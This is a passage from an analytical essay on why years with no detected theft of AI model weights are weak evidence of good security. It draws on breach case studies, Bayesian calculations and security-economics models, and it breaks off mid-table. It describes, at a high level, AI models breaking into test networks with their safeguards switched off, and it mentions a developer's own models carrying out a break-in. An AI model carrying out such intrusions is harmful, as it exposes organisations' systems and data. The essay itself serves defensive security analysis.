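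Nortel discovered the breach in 2004 and traced it to internet addresses in China. Shields spent six months investigating. But the company did too little to keep the hackers out, and the attacks continued on and off until it filed for bankruptcy in 2009, according to Datamation's *Chinese hackers suspected in long term Nortel breach*. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) reports that in 2009 Shields found spying software on company laptops that was sending emails and other sensitive information to servers near Beijing over an encrypted connection. The hackers had hidden such software so deeply that Nortel needed years to understand the extent of the intrusion, according to *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012).

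Nortel never identified the hackers or closed the hole they used. Light Reading's *Nortel Got Super-Hacked* reports the Journal's suspicion that infected computers went to the companies that bought parts of Nortel after it collapsed. The Chinese government denied involvement.

Most of this account comes from one former employee, though he was well placed to know. If he is right, the hackers had access for about nine years, but the dwell time was about four, because dwell time is counted only until discovery. Intruders can also survive an investigation. At one company, the operators of the BRICKSTORM backdoor installed a new copy after investigators had started work, and set it to stay silent until a date months later.

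### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 hackers read the email of senior American officials using a signing key they had stolen from Microsoft. A signing key is a secret number that a company uses to mark login passes as genuine, and anyone with a copy can forge passes that the company's systems will accept. A thief can copy a signing key, like a model's weights, without the owner losing anything. The fullest account of the breach is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts that investigated major breaches.

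Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand until 2021, when Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to the procedure. Microsoft had no automatic alerts for the age of active keys. Unlike an outage, which customers notice within minutes, an old key causes no trouble until a thief uses it.

The thieves belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the board links to the Chinese government. The key should have worked only for private email accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open company and government accounts too. The hackers used it to read those accounts from 15 May 2023, perhaps earlier. The board could not be sure when they started because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

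Microsoft had noticed nothing when one of its customers, the US State Department, saw odd activity in its email system on 15 June. The next day, an alert written by the department's staff went off several times. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff looked into it and contacted Microsoft the same day.

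Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device. It took ten days to realise they were forging passes with one of its own keys. Meanwhile it began looking for other victims, and eventually identified 21 more organisations and 503 personal accounts that the hackers had reached. They had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Most of the victims had no way of discovering the intrusion themselves. If the State Department had bought a cheaper licence or dismissed the alert as another false alarm, all 22 organisations might have remained unaware of the intrusion.

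The board's account does not explain how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including a disloyal insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and assigned teams to each. Nine months later it had not found the answer. It had told the public in September 2023 that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

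Storm-0558 had already been inside Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. It got in through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are probably connected, because it knows of no other time when the group was in its network, but it has produced no specific evidence of this and has no logs that show the key being stolen. The board could not rule out that the hackers took other keys as well.

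The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft is one of the world's largest technology companies and had strong reasons to investigate, but it could not find out how a thief had taken one of its most valuable secrets.

The hackers read emails for about a month before the State Department noticed, and a statistician would record that month as the dwell time. If they took the key in 2021, the theft itself stayed hidden for about two years. It was discovered only because the hackers had to use what they had stolen on the victim's own servers, where the forged passes left traces. Someone with a copy of a model's weights would not need the developer's servers to use it.

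## What does a record with no known theft prove?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI model's weights. No theft from a leading developer appears to have become public in the year since. This is some evidence that the weights are safe, but its strength depends mostly on how likely a theft is to be detected.

### The closest case so far

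Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first notice, the company reported no sign that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 9 November it announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models included weights.

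It isn't clear that this counts as a theft of weights, because the models were unfinished and the intruders may not have kept a usable copy. They didn't get a leading developer's best model. But for about a month, a customer who relied on the first notice would have wrongly believed that its models were untouched, even though Fireworks was already investigating. A developer that doesn't know about a break-in has no investigation that could correct that belief.

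The culprits also committed a kind of theft that is fairly easy to notice. Fireworks connects its breaches with a wave of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it. This can cost a victim more than $100,000 in a day (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

The public learns of a theft only if someone discovers and discloses it. If developers discovered half of all thefts and a fifth of those became public, outsiders would hear about one theft in ten. OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in to its staff forum from the public for fifteen months, so a developer that discovered a theft could plausibly keep it secret too. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence than a developer's own clean record, which can itself be weak evidence.

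### Three clean years at one developer

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The numbers in the calculations below are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose a developer's security is either weak, with a 30 per cent chance of theft each year, or strong, with a 2 per cent chance. Before looking at the record, the developer considers the two equally likely. For simplicity, assume that at most one theft happens each year and that the developer either discovers it within the year, with probability d, or never does.

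A year stays clean unless a theft happens and the developer discovers it. The chance of a clean year is therefore 1 − 0.3d with weak security and 1 − 0.02d with strong security. For three clean years in a row, these chances are cubed. Because the two possibilities started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(weak, given three clean years) = (1 − 0.3d)³ / [(1 − 0.3d)³ + (1 − 0.02d)³]

If a developer detects a tenth of thefts, the chance of three years with no known theft is 0.97³, or 91 per cent, with weak security and 0.998³, or 99 per cent, with strong security. Both kinds of developer will usually have a clean record, so the record hardly helps to tell them apart.

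| Share of thefts detected (d) | Chance of three clean years if weak | Chance of three clean years if strong | Chance that security is weak, after three clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| A tenth | 91% | 99% | 48% |
| Half | 61% | 97% | 39% |
| Nine tenths | 39% | 95% | 29% |
| All | 34% | 94% | 27% |

After three years with no known theft, even a developer that detects every theft has a 27 per cent chance of having weak security, because a developer with weak security has about a one in three chance of going three years without a theft. More years with no known theft would help, but very slowly when detection is poor. A developer that detects a tenth of thefts needs about 31 such years to learn as much as one that detects nine tenths learns in three.

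A manager who forgets about undetected thefts will calculate as if d were 1. If d is actually 0.1, the manager will put the chance of weak security at 27 per cent, when the record justifies lowering it only to 48 per cent. A clean record is still evidence of good security, but the manager overestimates its strength.

A clean record can even make weak security slightly more likely, if weak developers are much worse at detecting thefts. The table uses the same detection rate for weak and strong developers, but a company that neglects security probably neglects detection too. Suppose a weak developer detects 5 per cent of thefts and a strong one detects 90 per cent. Three years with no detected theft are then slightly more likely at the weak developer (95.6 per cent) than at the strong one (94.7 per cent), so a clean record raises the chance that security is weak to just above 50 per cent. With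 these theft rates, and with the strong developer still detecting 90 per cent, this happens whenever the weak developer detects fewer than 6 per cent of thefts.

### Has a theft already happened?

A developer may also want to know whether somebody already has its weights. Suppose it initially puts the chance of a theft during some past period at 20 per cent, and it has noticed none. If d is the probability that it would detect a theft, then the probability that a theft happened and the developer missed it is 0.2 × (1 − d). The probability that there was no theft is 0.8. Given that the developer has noticed no theft, the chance that one happened is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

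If d is 0.9, the chance that a theft has occurred falls from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent, and the developer has little reason to worry about past theft. If d is 0.1, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent.

In reality d depends on the thief. In the earlier example, it was 95 per cent for criminals and 28 per cent for states. Suppose the 20 per cent consists of a 10 per cent chance of theft by criminals and a 10 per cent chance of theft by a state, and ignore the possibility of both. If the developer has noticed nothing, the chance of a criminal theft drops to 0.6 per cent, while the chance of a state theft drops only to 8.2 per cent. If there was a theft, the odds that a state rather than criminals did it have therefore risen from even to about 14 to 1.

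### Rare thefts or rare discoveries

More data would normally settle a question like this. Here it can't, because the number of detected thefts depends on the theft rate and the detection probability only through their product. Three imaginary developers show the problem:

| Yearly chance of theft | Share of thefts detected | Yearly chance of a detected theft | Average number of thefts in a century |
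|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All | 3% | 3 |
| 6% | Half | 3% | 6 |
| 30% | A tenth | 3% | 30 |

All three developers discover an average of three thefts in a century, although one suffers ten times as many as another. A statistician with a thousand years of their records could estimate the 3 per cent annual rate of discovered theft precisely but could not tell which developer was which. The developer in the Bayesian calculation above could learn something from its record only because the example supplied a value for d.

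The theft rate is the product of two unknowns: how often capable thieves try and how often they succeed. A developer may have a clean record because its defences work or because no capable thief has tried them. In the second case, the model could be stolen as soon as it becomes worth stealing.

To separate these quantities, somebody has to know an attack happened whether or not the victim noticed it. Authorised testers can do this because they know when they broke in. Testers from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, gained extensive control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The other noticed nothing, so its record would still show no theft if the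 testers had been spies.

Two organisations are far too few to estimate a detection probability, and neither was an AI developer. Still, the test gives good reason to take low values of d seriously in practice. It also shows that using a single value of d is misleading, because one of these organisations could probably have learned something from its record and the other almost nothing.

### Pooling the records of several developers

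One company's three years are a small sample, and pooling the whole industry's records would give a larger one. Five developers that each went three years without a known theft would together have 15 developer-years.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records with no events. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher p would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians treat 3/n as an upper bound. For 15 developer-years, the bound is 3/15, or 20 per cent a year. The exact calculation gives 18 per cent.

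This is a bound on detected thefts. The bound on all thefts is higher, because it has to be divided by d:

- If developers detect nine tenths of thefts, the bound is about 22 per cent a year.
- If they detect half, it is 40 per cent.
- If they detect a tenth, it is 200 per cent.

A yearly probability can't exceed 100 per cent, so in the last case the record doesn't rule out any yearly probability of theft. If the bound were treated as a rate, it would allow two thefts a year at every developer.

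Suppose all five developers have weak security, and each has a 30 per cent chance per year of having its weights stolen. Suppose also that they detect a tenth of thefts. Over the three years they would suffer four or five thefts on average, but there would still be a 63 per cent chance that they discovered no thefts. Even with weak security, the industry would therefore more likely than not have a record with no known theft.

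At this level of detection, the five developers would need 300 developer-years with no known theft, or 60 years, to bring the upper bound on the yearly chance of theft down to 10 per cent. If they detected nine tenths of thefts, they would need about 33 developer-years, or less than seven years.

Pooling also treats the developers as interchangeable. The result is a bound on their average, so one company could be much worse than the others. A thief who wants a leading model and doesn't care whose it is will probably target that company.

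### Old records and new attackers

These calculations give a distant year with no known theft as much weight as a recent one. That makes sense only if attackers stay about as capable as they were, but AI models became much better at breaking into networks during 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), no model completed an attack on its small, weakly defended network until April. AISI has since built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to build, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design, and nobody planted a weakness for the models to find. The models started without login details for the company's network and had to gain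 administrative control of its research section.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. The head of the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

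*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. One of Windows' protections for login data was off, and a mistake in the network's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models only had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Someone stealing weights would also have to get terabytes of data out.

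The test is evidence of how easily an attacker could get in, but not of how often a developer would detect such an attack, because nobody was watching the network. The $168 is well below the $1,000 that RAND allows even for the weakest attackers on its scale, although such attackers would first need a comparable model without effective safeguards.

A developer whose network would have stopped every AI model in March could therefore be vulnerable by December without having changed anything. Its earlier years without a known theft would mostly show that it had withstood weaker attackers. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concludes that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

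Real attacks seem to have changed quickly too. In September, attacks had not yet risen to match the warnings about AI, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The earlier lack of a rise was real, but it did not predict what happened in the autumn. The NCSC also says that these attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, so the rise is a bigger problem for organisations that neglect basic security than for well-defended ones.

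One rough way to allow for change is to give each year in a record half the weight of the year after it. The latest year counts as 1, the one before as a half, the one before that as a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds two years, however long the record. Even with perfect detection, two clean years can't exclude a yearly chance of theft of about 78 per cent at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Five developers together would never have more than ten years' worth of evidence, which can't exclude a yearly chance of about 26 per cent.

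Halving is arbitrary, and defences change as well as attacks. A developer that has just rebuilt its network may be much safer than its record suggests. Either way, the old years are evidence about how well earlier defences worked against earlier attacks.

The most recent year has a different weakness, because a theft from last month has had little time to be discovered. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the break-ins its own models carried out, even though it had written records of it. So d is lowest for the years most like the present.

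### Wouldn't a stolen model have shown itself by now?

A sceptic could reply that a theft can also be detected outside the developer's network. Leading models are extremely valuable, and a thief would want to use one. If somebody had stolen one years ago, the argument goes, a suspiciously good model would have appeared somewhere, or a defector or careless employee would have talked.

This is a reasonable argument against some kinds of theft. Anyone who wanted fame, a ransom or customers would probably have shown the model to somebody. The argument also fits American security agencies' accusation that six Chinese AI companies have distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that already had a model's weights would have less reason to distill it.

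Companies might still have some reason to distill a developer's models even if the weights had already been stolen. Stolen weights go out of date, while distillation gives access to the developer's latest release. And an intelligence agency that had stolen a model might not share it with its country's companies, since every extra user would make the theft more likely to be discovered.

A stolen model might not look suspicious either. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on hacking tasks in tests that AISI ran in 2025, and the gap later narrowed. A thief who waited a year could release a slightly altered copy that was no better than what others could already download. If people noticed that it resembled the original, the obvious explanation would be distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The sceptic's argument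 is stronger for the newest models. AISI warns that open-weight models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in hacking ability, so a stolen copy of one of the newest models could stand out for longer if the thief let anyone else use it.

A state that stole a model might use it only for hacking. The victims might notice that an AI was attacking them but not be able to tell which one. Hugging Face, for example, couldn't identify the model that attacked it in July. Such attacks are now common, and the NCSC attributes their low cost largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, so an attack wouldn't necessarily suggest that a model had been stolen.

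The sceptic's argument amounts to a higher value of d in the calculation of past theft. Suppose a developer's own monitoring would catch a tenth of thefts, and half of those it missed would have come to light by now through the stolen model. Then d rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and a 20 per cent estimated probability of a past theft falls to 10 per cent instead of 18. If only one in twenty of the missed thefts would have come to light this way, which may be closer to the truth when a state steals the model and keeps it private, the probability falls to about 17.6 per cent.

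## How would one-sided feedback push security down?

A misleading record does harm only when somebody uses it to decide how much security to have. Two small models with invented numbers illustrate what happens then. In both, a "level" is a unit of protection that cuts the theft rate by a fixed proportion, which may not be how RAND's levels work.

### A planner who counts only known thefts

Suppose each level of security costs c a year and a theft costs L. With no security there would be θ0 thefts a year, and at level s there are θ0·exp(−k·s), where k measures how much each level helps. A planner wants the lowest total of security costs and expected losses:

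c·s + L·θ0·exp(−k·s)

More security is worth buying as long as it saves more than it costs. Near level s, the cost rises at a rate of c per level and the expected loss falls at a rate of k·L·θ0·exp(−k·s). Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the best level:

s* = ln(k·L·θ0/c) / k

Suppose the planner estimates the theft rate from the company's records and assumes they include every theft. If the company detects only a share d of thefts, the planner puts d·θ0 into the formula instead of θ0, and the answer is too low by ln(1/d)/k.

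For example, suppose each added level of security cuts thefts tenfold (so k is ln 10, or about 2.3) and costs $23 million a year. Each theft costs $10 billion, and without security there would be one a year. The best choice is level 3, with one theft in a thousand years. Security then costs $69 million a year and the expected loss is $10 million, for a total of $79 million. A planner whose company detects a tenth of its thefts chooses level 2 instead. The company saves $23 million a year on security, but its expected loss rises by $90 million.

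The planner sees only a tenth of that $90 million. According to the company's records, level 3 would cost another $23 million to save $9 million, so refusing it looks like good management. More data would not correct the mistake. At level 2, the company has one theft a century and detects a tenth of them, so it will discover one every thousand years, just as the planner expects.

| Share of thefts detected (d) | Shortfall if each level cuts theft tenfold | Shortfall if each level halves theft | Thefts compared with the best plan |
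|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tenths | 0.05 levels | 0.15 levels | 1.1 times as many |
| Half | 0.3 levels | 1 level | 2 times as many |
| A tenth | 1 level | 3.3 levels | 10 times as many |
| A hundredth | 2 levels | 6.6 levels | 100 times as many |

The shortfall is small for a company that misses one theft in ten, but it matters when detection is very poor, as it may be for thefts by states. The shortfall also changes if the planner has other numbers wrong. If staff complaints lead the planner to believe that security costs twice what it does, the shortfalls in the first column grow by another 0.3 levels. If nobody counts the experiments that researchers never propose because of the rules, the planner will underestimate the cost, which pushes security up.

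### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a well-known economic model of the same kind. In the model, a firm knows how likely an attack is, how likely it is to succeed and how much a successful one would cost. Each extra dollar spent on security makes success less likely, but helps less than the one before. The firm should spend until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. In one of the paper's two families of curves, the chance of a breach falls exponentially with spending, as the theft rate does in the planner's formula.

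Their most quoted result is that, for both families of curves, the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the loss the firm would expect without the extra security. The same limit holds for the planner's formula. If x stands for k·L·θ0/c, the best budget divided by the expected loss is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e when x equals e.

Poor detection lowers this ceiling. If a theft costs $100 million instead of $10 billion, and prices stay as in the example, the best plan is level 1, which costs $23 million a year, or 23 per cent of the expected loss. A planner who detects a tenth of thefts sees an expected loss of only $10 million, which gives a ceiling of $3.7 million. The right budget is about six times that ceiling, and under the formula, the planner's best choice is to buy no security.

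*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the 37 per cent rule to companies' controls on AI agents and describes anyone who spends more as over-insuring. It adds that an organisation can't know what its controls are worth if it can't reconstruct what its agents did. This matters because the rule is only as accurate as the estimate of the loss.

In one situation Gordon and Loeb's model gives the opposite result, and failing to detect breaches leads a firm to spend too much on security. In their exponential family, spending on security does very little when an attack is almost certain to succeed, so a firm may do best to give up on protecting its most exposed information. With one set of their numbers, including a potential loss of $400,000, security is worth buying only if an attack's chance of success is between roughly 10 and 70 per cent. If the true chance is 80 per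 cent but the firm believes it is 40 because it detects only half of the breaches, it will spend about $42,000 when the best budget is zero. If no system can seriously hinder the most capable states, as some of RAND's experts thought, a developer that underestimates those states could waste money trying to stop them.

Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't explain how the firm learns its chances of attack and breach. They admit there is no simple procedure for finding them, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to using the model, still lists the breach probability among its two main limitations. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and the theft of a leading AI model's weights could well involve both. The attacker in their model doesn't react to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders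 in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds one who does, and finds that the original model then recommends too little security in a broad range of cases.

### A rule of thumb

A company may not calculate anything. Its managers may just relax a little whenever things have been quiet and tighten up after a theft. Suppose security drops by a after each period with no detected theft and rises by b after each period with one. If θ is the chance of a theft in a period, the chance of a detected theft is d·θ, and the average change in security is

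b·d·θ − a·(1 − d·θ)

Security stops drifting when this is zero, which happens at a theft rate of

θ = a / (d·(a + b))

Suppose a is 0.05 and b is 0.95. After one detected theft, 19 quiet periods bring security back to where it was, so a company's security settles at the level where it detects one theft in every 20 periods. A company that detects half of its thefts then suffers two in every 20 periods, a rate of 10 per cent. A company that detects a tenth suffers ten, a rate of 50 per cent. Both have the same record of detected thefts in 5 per cent of periods, but the second loses its weights five times as often.

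Security settles ln(1/d)/k lower than it would at a company that follows the same rule but detects every theft. This is the same shortfall as the planner's, but the company reaches it without calculating anything.

The rule itself is quite sensible. Researchers use a similar one, described in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method* (Kaernbach, 1991), to test people's senses. The tester makes a signal one step weaker after each right answer and three steps stronger after each wrong one, and ends up near the strength at which the person is right 75 per cent of the time. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) apply such a rule to forecasts that give a range instead of a single number, widening the range after a miss and narrowing it after a hit. They prove that the long-run share of misses reaches its target however the data behave.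 With steps of 0.05 after a hit and 0.95 after a miss, that share would be within two percentage points of the 5 per cent target after 100 forecasts.

So a company that detected every theft could use this rule to hold thefts at 5 per cent even as attackers improved. With poor detection, the rule holds detected thefts at 5 per cent but doesn't limit undetected ones. The rule can also fail completely. Gibbs and Candès rely on misses becoming certain if the range gets narrow enough. But a company that detects fewer than one theft in 20 might have its weights stolen in every period and still have detected thefts stay below 5 per cent, so its security would keep falling until there was nothing left to cut.

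The size of the reaction also matters. If a detected theft raised security by 2.95 levels instead of 0.95, a company that detects a tenth of thefts would settle at a theft rate of about 17 per cent instead of 50. But the company can react only to thefts it detects. Security also drifts down slowly, losing one level over 20 quiet periods. A company that reviews its security once a year would take two decades to lose a level, so for a young AI developer the model predicts little more than the direction of change.

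### When is it safe to wait for attacks?

Some security economists recommend waiting before adding some defences. Böhme and Moore (2010) model a defender who faces 25 possible threats and isn't sure which is easiest for an attacker, while the attacker knows and always uses the easiest. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once should block 12 threats. One who can add defences later should block only nine at first and see what the attacker does. Waiting raises the share of rounds in which an attack succeeds from 2.4 to 6.1 per cent, but it also raises the return on security spending from 31 to 53 per cent, because less money goes on threats that never materialise.

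In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender notices every attack, and each one costs $25,000 against an asset worth $1 million. If the defender noticed only a tenth of attacks, it would suffer an average of ten attacks, and lose a quarter of the asset's value, for each one it could learn from. With model weights, the first attack may cause the entire loss.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a defender who gradually moves money towards whatever attackers have used can do about as well, in the long run, as the best fixed plan drawn up with full knowledge of the system. The proof assumes that the defender can see past attacks, survive several of them, and shift the budget without penalty. A developer guarding its weights against a state may not meet any of these conditions, since the theft can stay hidden, nobody can reverse it,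 and much of the money for the highest security levels goes into buildings and hardware.

### Monitoring that hides its own weakness

Both models treat d as fixed, but companies choose how much to spend on monitoring. If three companies each suffer a theft in 20 per cent of periods, and detect 90, 50 and 10 per cent of those thefts, they see thefts in 18, 10 and 2 per cent of periods. Under the rule of thumb, where the dividing line is 5 per cent, the first two tighten their security, while the third relaxes because it misses most of its thefts.

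Better monitoring would at first make security look worse. If the company that had settled at a 50 per cent theft rate began detecting half of thefts instead of a tenth, its detected thefts would rise from 5 to 25 per cent of periods, even though its defences were no weaker. An executive who judged the security chief by the number of known thefts would punish the chief for improving the monitoring.

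It gets worse if cutting security also cuts monitoring, which is plausible because the same team and budget often cover both. In this invented example, a company follows the same rule of thumb:

| Level | Thefts per period | Share detected | Detected thefts per period | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | Stays at the bottom |
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 2% | Relaxes |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 10% | Tightens |
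| 3 | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | Relaxes slightly |

A company that starts at level 2 sees many thefts and climbs towards level 3. One that starts at level 1 has twice as many thefts but sees a fifth as many, so it tends to fall to level 0, where its record looks even better. Discovering a theft could raise it almost to level 2, but it needs only 20 quiet periods to reach level 0, and the chance of getting them is at least two in three. Two companies with the same rule and the same attackers can therefore end up at very different security levels because they started at different ones.

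### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have studied one-sided feedback since the early 1990s under the name "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) explains that the name comes from sorting apples in a packaging plant, where a worker looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. The worker can learn whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's version, from *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, a learner accepts or rejects each item and gets feedback only on the ones it accepts.

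Handling alerts is a problem of this type. A security team that investigates an alert usually finds out whether something was wrong, but if it dismisses the alert, it learns nothing and may go on dismissing similar ones for years. The usual remedy is to check some cases at random that would otherwise be passed over, as *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) does in training software to label text. A security team can do this with little extra work by investigating a random sample of the alerts it would have ignored. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that a learner can manage without random choice whenever the problem is learnable at all and some rule the learner is considering fits all the cases.

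These results count against the simplest version of the worry about AI developers, which is that one-sided feedback alone gives a learner a lasting bias. A learner who knows which outcomes are missing can plan around them, and in the learnable cases the share of mistakes shrinks towards zero. The planner and the rule of thumb go wrong because they treat a missing outcome as a good one.

Choosing a security level resembles apple tasting much less. To "taste" weaker security, a developer would have to lower its defences now and then and see whether anyone stole the weights. That would be reckless, and also a poor test, because the developer might not notice the theft. Even investigating an alert, the equivalent of tasting an apple, can give the wrong answer, as it did when Google's investigator at first cleared Linwei Ding.

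*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a situation closer to the developer's. The learner never finds out whether any prediction it made was right. In each round it must either predict or give up its turn to see the correct answer. By checking at random, it can do nearly as well as the best fixed setting in the long run, and the checks can be rare, about one round in ten over a thousand rounds and one in a hundred over a million. But each check reveals the truth for certain, and a developer has no such way to find out whether somebody copied its weights.

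### The hot stove effect

People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, which biases what they learn. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes this bias in organisations, and Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* illustrates it with a cat that has burned itself on a hot stove and will not jump on a cold one either. People who have bad luck with an option at first stop trying it and never learn that it was better than it looked, whereas those who have good luck carry on and find out the truth. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and the bias is strongest against risky or unfamiliar options.

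The effect fits strict controls rather well. Suppose a new approval system takes up ten hours of a team's time a week in the long run, and is worth having if it takes up less than 12. In the first month, half of the companies that try it start badly and lose 16 hours a week, while the other half start smoothly and lose four. The first group scraps the system and goes on believing that it takes 16 hours. The second keeps it and learns that it takes ten. The average belief is then 13 hours, which is an exaggerated c in the planner's formula, and half of the companies have given up a control that was worth keeping.

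This can happen even if companies don't drop the control entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias persists when people just use a disliked option less often. A company that limits strict controls to one small team will gather less evidence about them than about its ordinary practice.

Weak security fits the theory badly. In the standard account, people who are too optimistic about an option keep using it until bad results correct them. But a developer that is too optimistic about weak security may never be corrected, because it doesn't experience an undetected theft as a bad result. If it does detect a theft early on, the hot stove effect pushes security up instead. The developer may adopt severe rules and never find out that milder ones would have been enough.

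Denrell and March find that slower learning reduces the bias but also means staying longer with options that really are bad. Slower learning would help the companies in the approval example, which judged the system after a single month, but it wouldn't help under the rule of thumb. Halving both a and b makes the company take longer to reach its resting theft rate but doesn't change that rate, which depends only on the ratio between a and b.

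### What breaks the mechanism

A planner who knows d can correct both models. In the first, dividing the number of detected thefts by d gives the right theft rate. In the second, suppose a company detects a tenth of thefts and wants a true theft rate of 5 per cent. It could raise security by 9.95 levels after each detected theft instead of 0.95, which makes no sense on a five-level scale. Or it could lower security by about 0.005 levels after each quiet period instead of 0.05, so that undoing the response to one detected theft would take 199 quiet periods instead of 19.

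The theory commonly assumes that the learner knows roughly how often feedback goes missing. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025), for instance, deals with a learner that receives feedback only some of the time but can tell when it hasn't received any. But a developer can't tell a period without a theft from one with a theft it missed, so it has to get d from something other than its own record.

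A rough guess at d helps, but the planner has to give the possibility of very poor detection more weight than its probability alone suggests. Suppose that, after seeing the record, the planner thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If d is 0.1, there are ten times as many thefts as the company detected, and if it is 0.9, there are 1.1 times as many, so the planner should expect about 5.6 times as many. Using the average d of 0.5 would give an estimate of only twice as many, which would leave security 0.4 levels short if each level cuts theft tenfold.

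Another kind of planner ignores the record of detected thefts and considers what attackers can do. RAND's security levels work this way. A developer that decides to withstand leading state hacking groups will aim for SL4 whether it has detected ten thefts or none, so d does not affect the decision. But it still has to decide which attackers are likely to try. If its executives conclude from several years without a detected theft that no state is interested in their weights, they may settle for SL3, and the undetected thefts will still have lowered security.

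## Do people and organisations learn this way when tested?

If executives took several years without a detected theft as a sign that no state wants their model weights, they would be making a kind of mistake that psychologists have studied in the laboratory since the early 2000s. Other researchers have tested how people react to near misses and how security managers spend a simulated company's money. Many of the results fit the worry that AI developers will make this mistake, but participants in these experiments usually see what they have lost.

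### Learning the odds from experience

In a decision from experience, people have to work out the odds from earlier outcomes, whereas in a decision from description they are told the odds. Barron and Erev (2003) studied decisions from experience in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*. Their participants chose between two buttons on a screen and saw the result each time, for 400 rounds according to *Description- versus experience-based choice*. One button always paid $3. The other had an 80 per cent chance of paying $4 and otherwise paid nothing. Participants chose the gamble 63 per cent of the time, but only 20 per cent of people chose it in an earlier experiment where they were told the odds. Those who learned from experience were apparently less bothered by the one-in-five chance of getting nothing.

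In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a set of choices and told half of them the odds. The other half could learn about the options by pressing each button as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before making one choice for real money. The table shows four of the six problems, with amounts in points worth two cents each.

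| Choice | Took the gamble when told the odds | Took the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|
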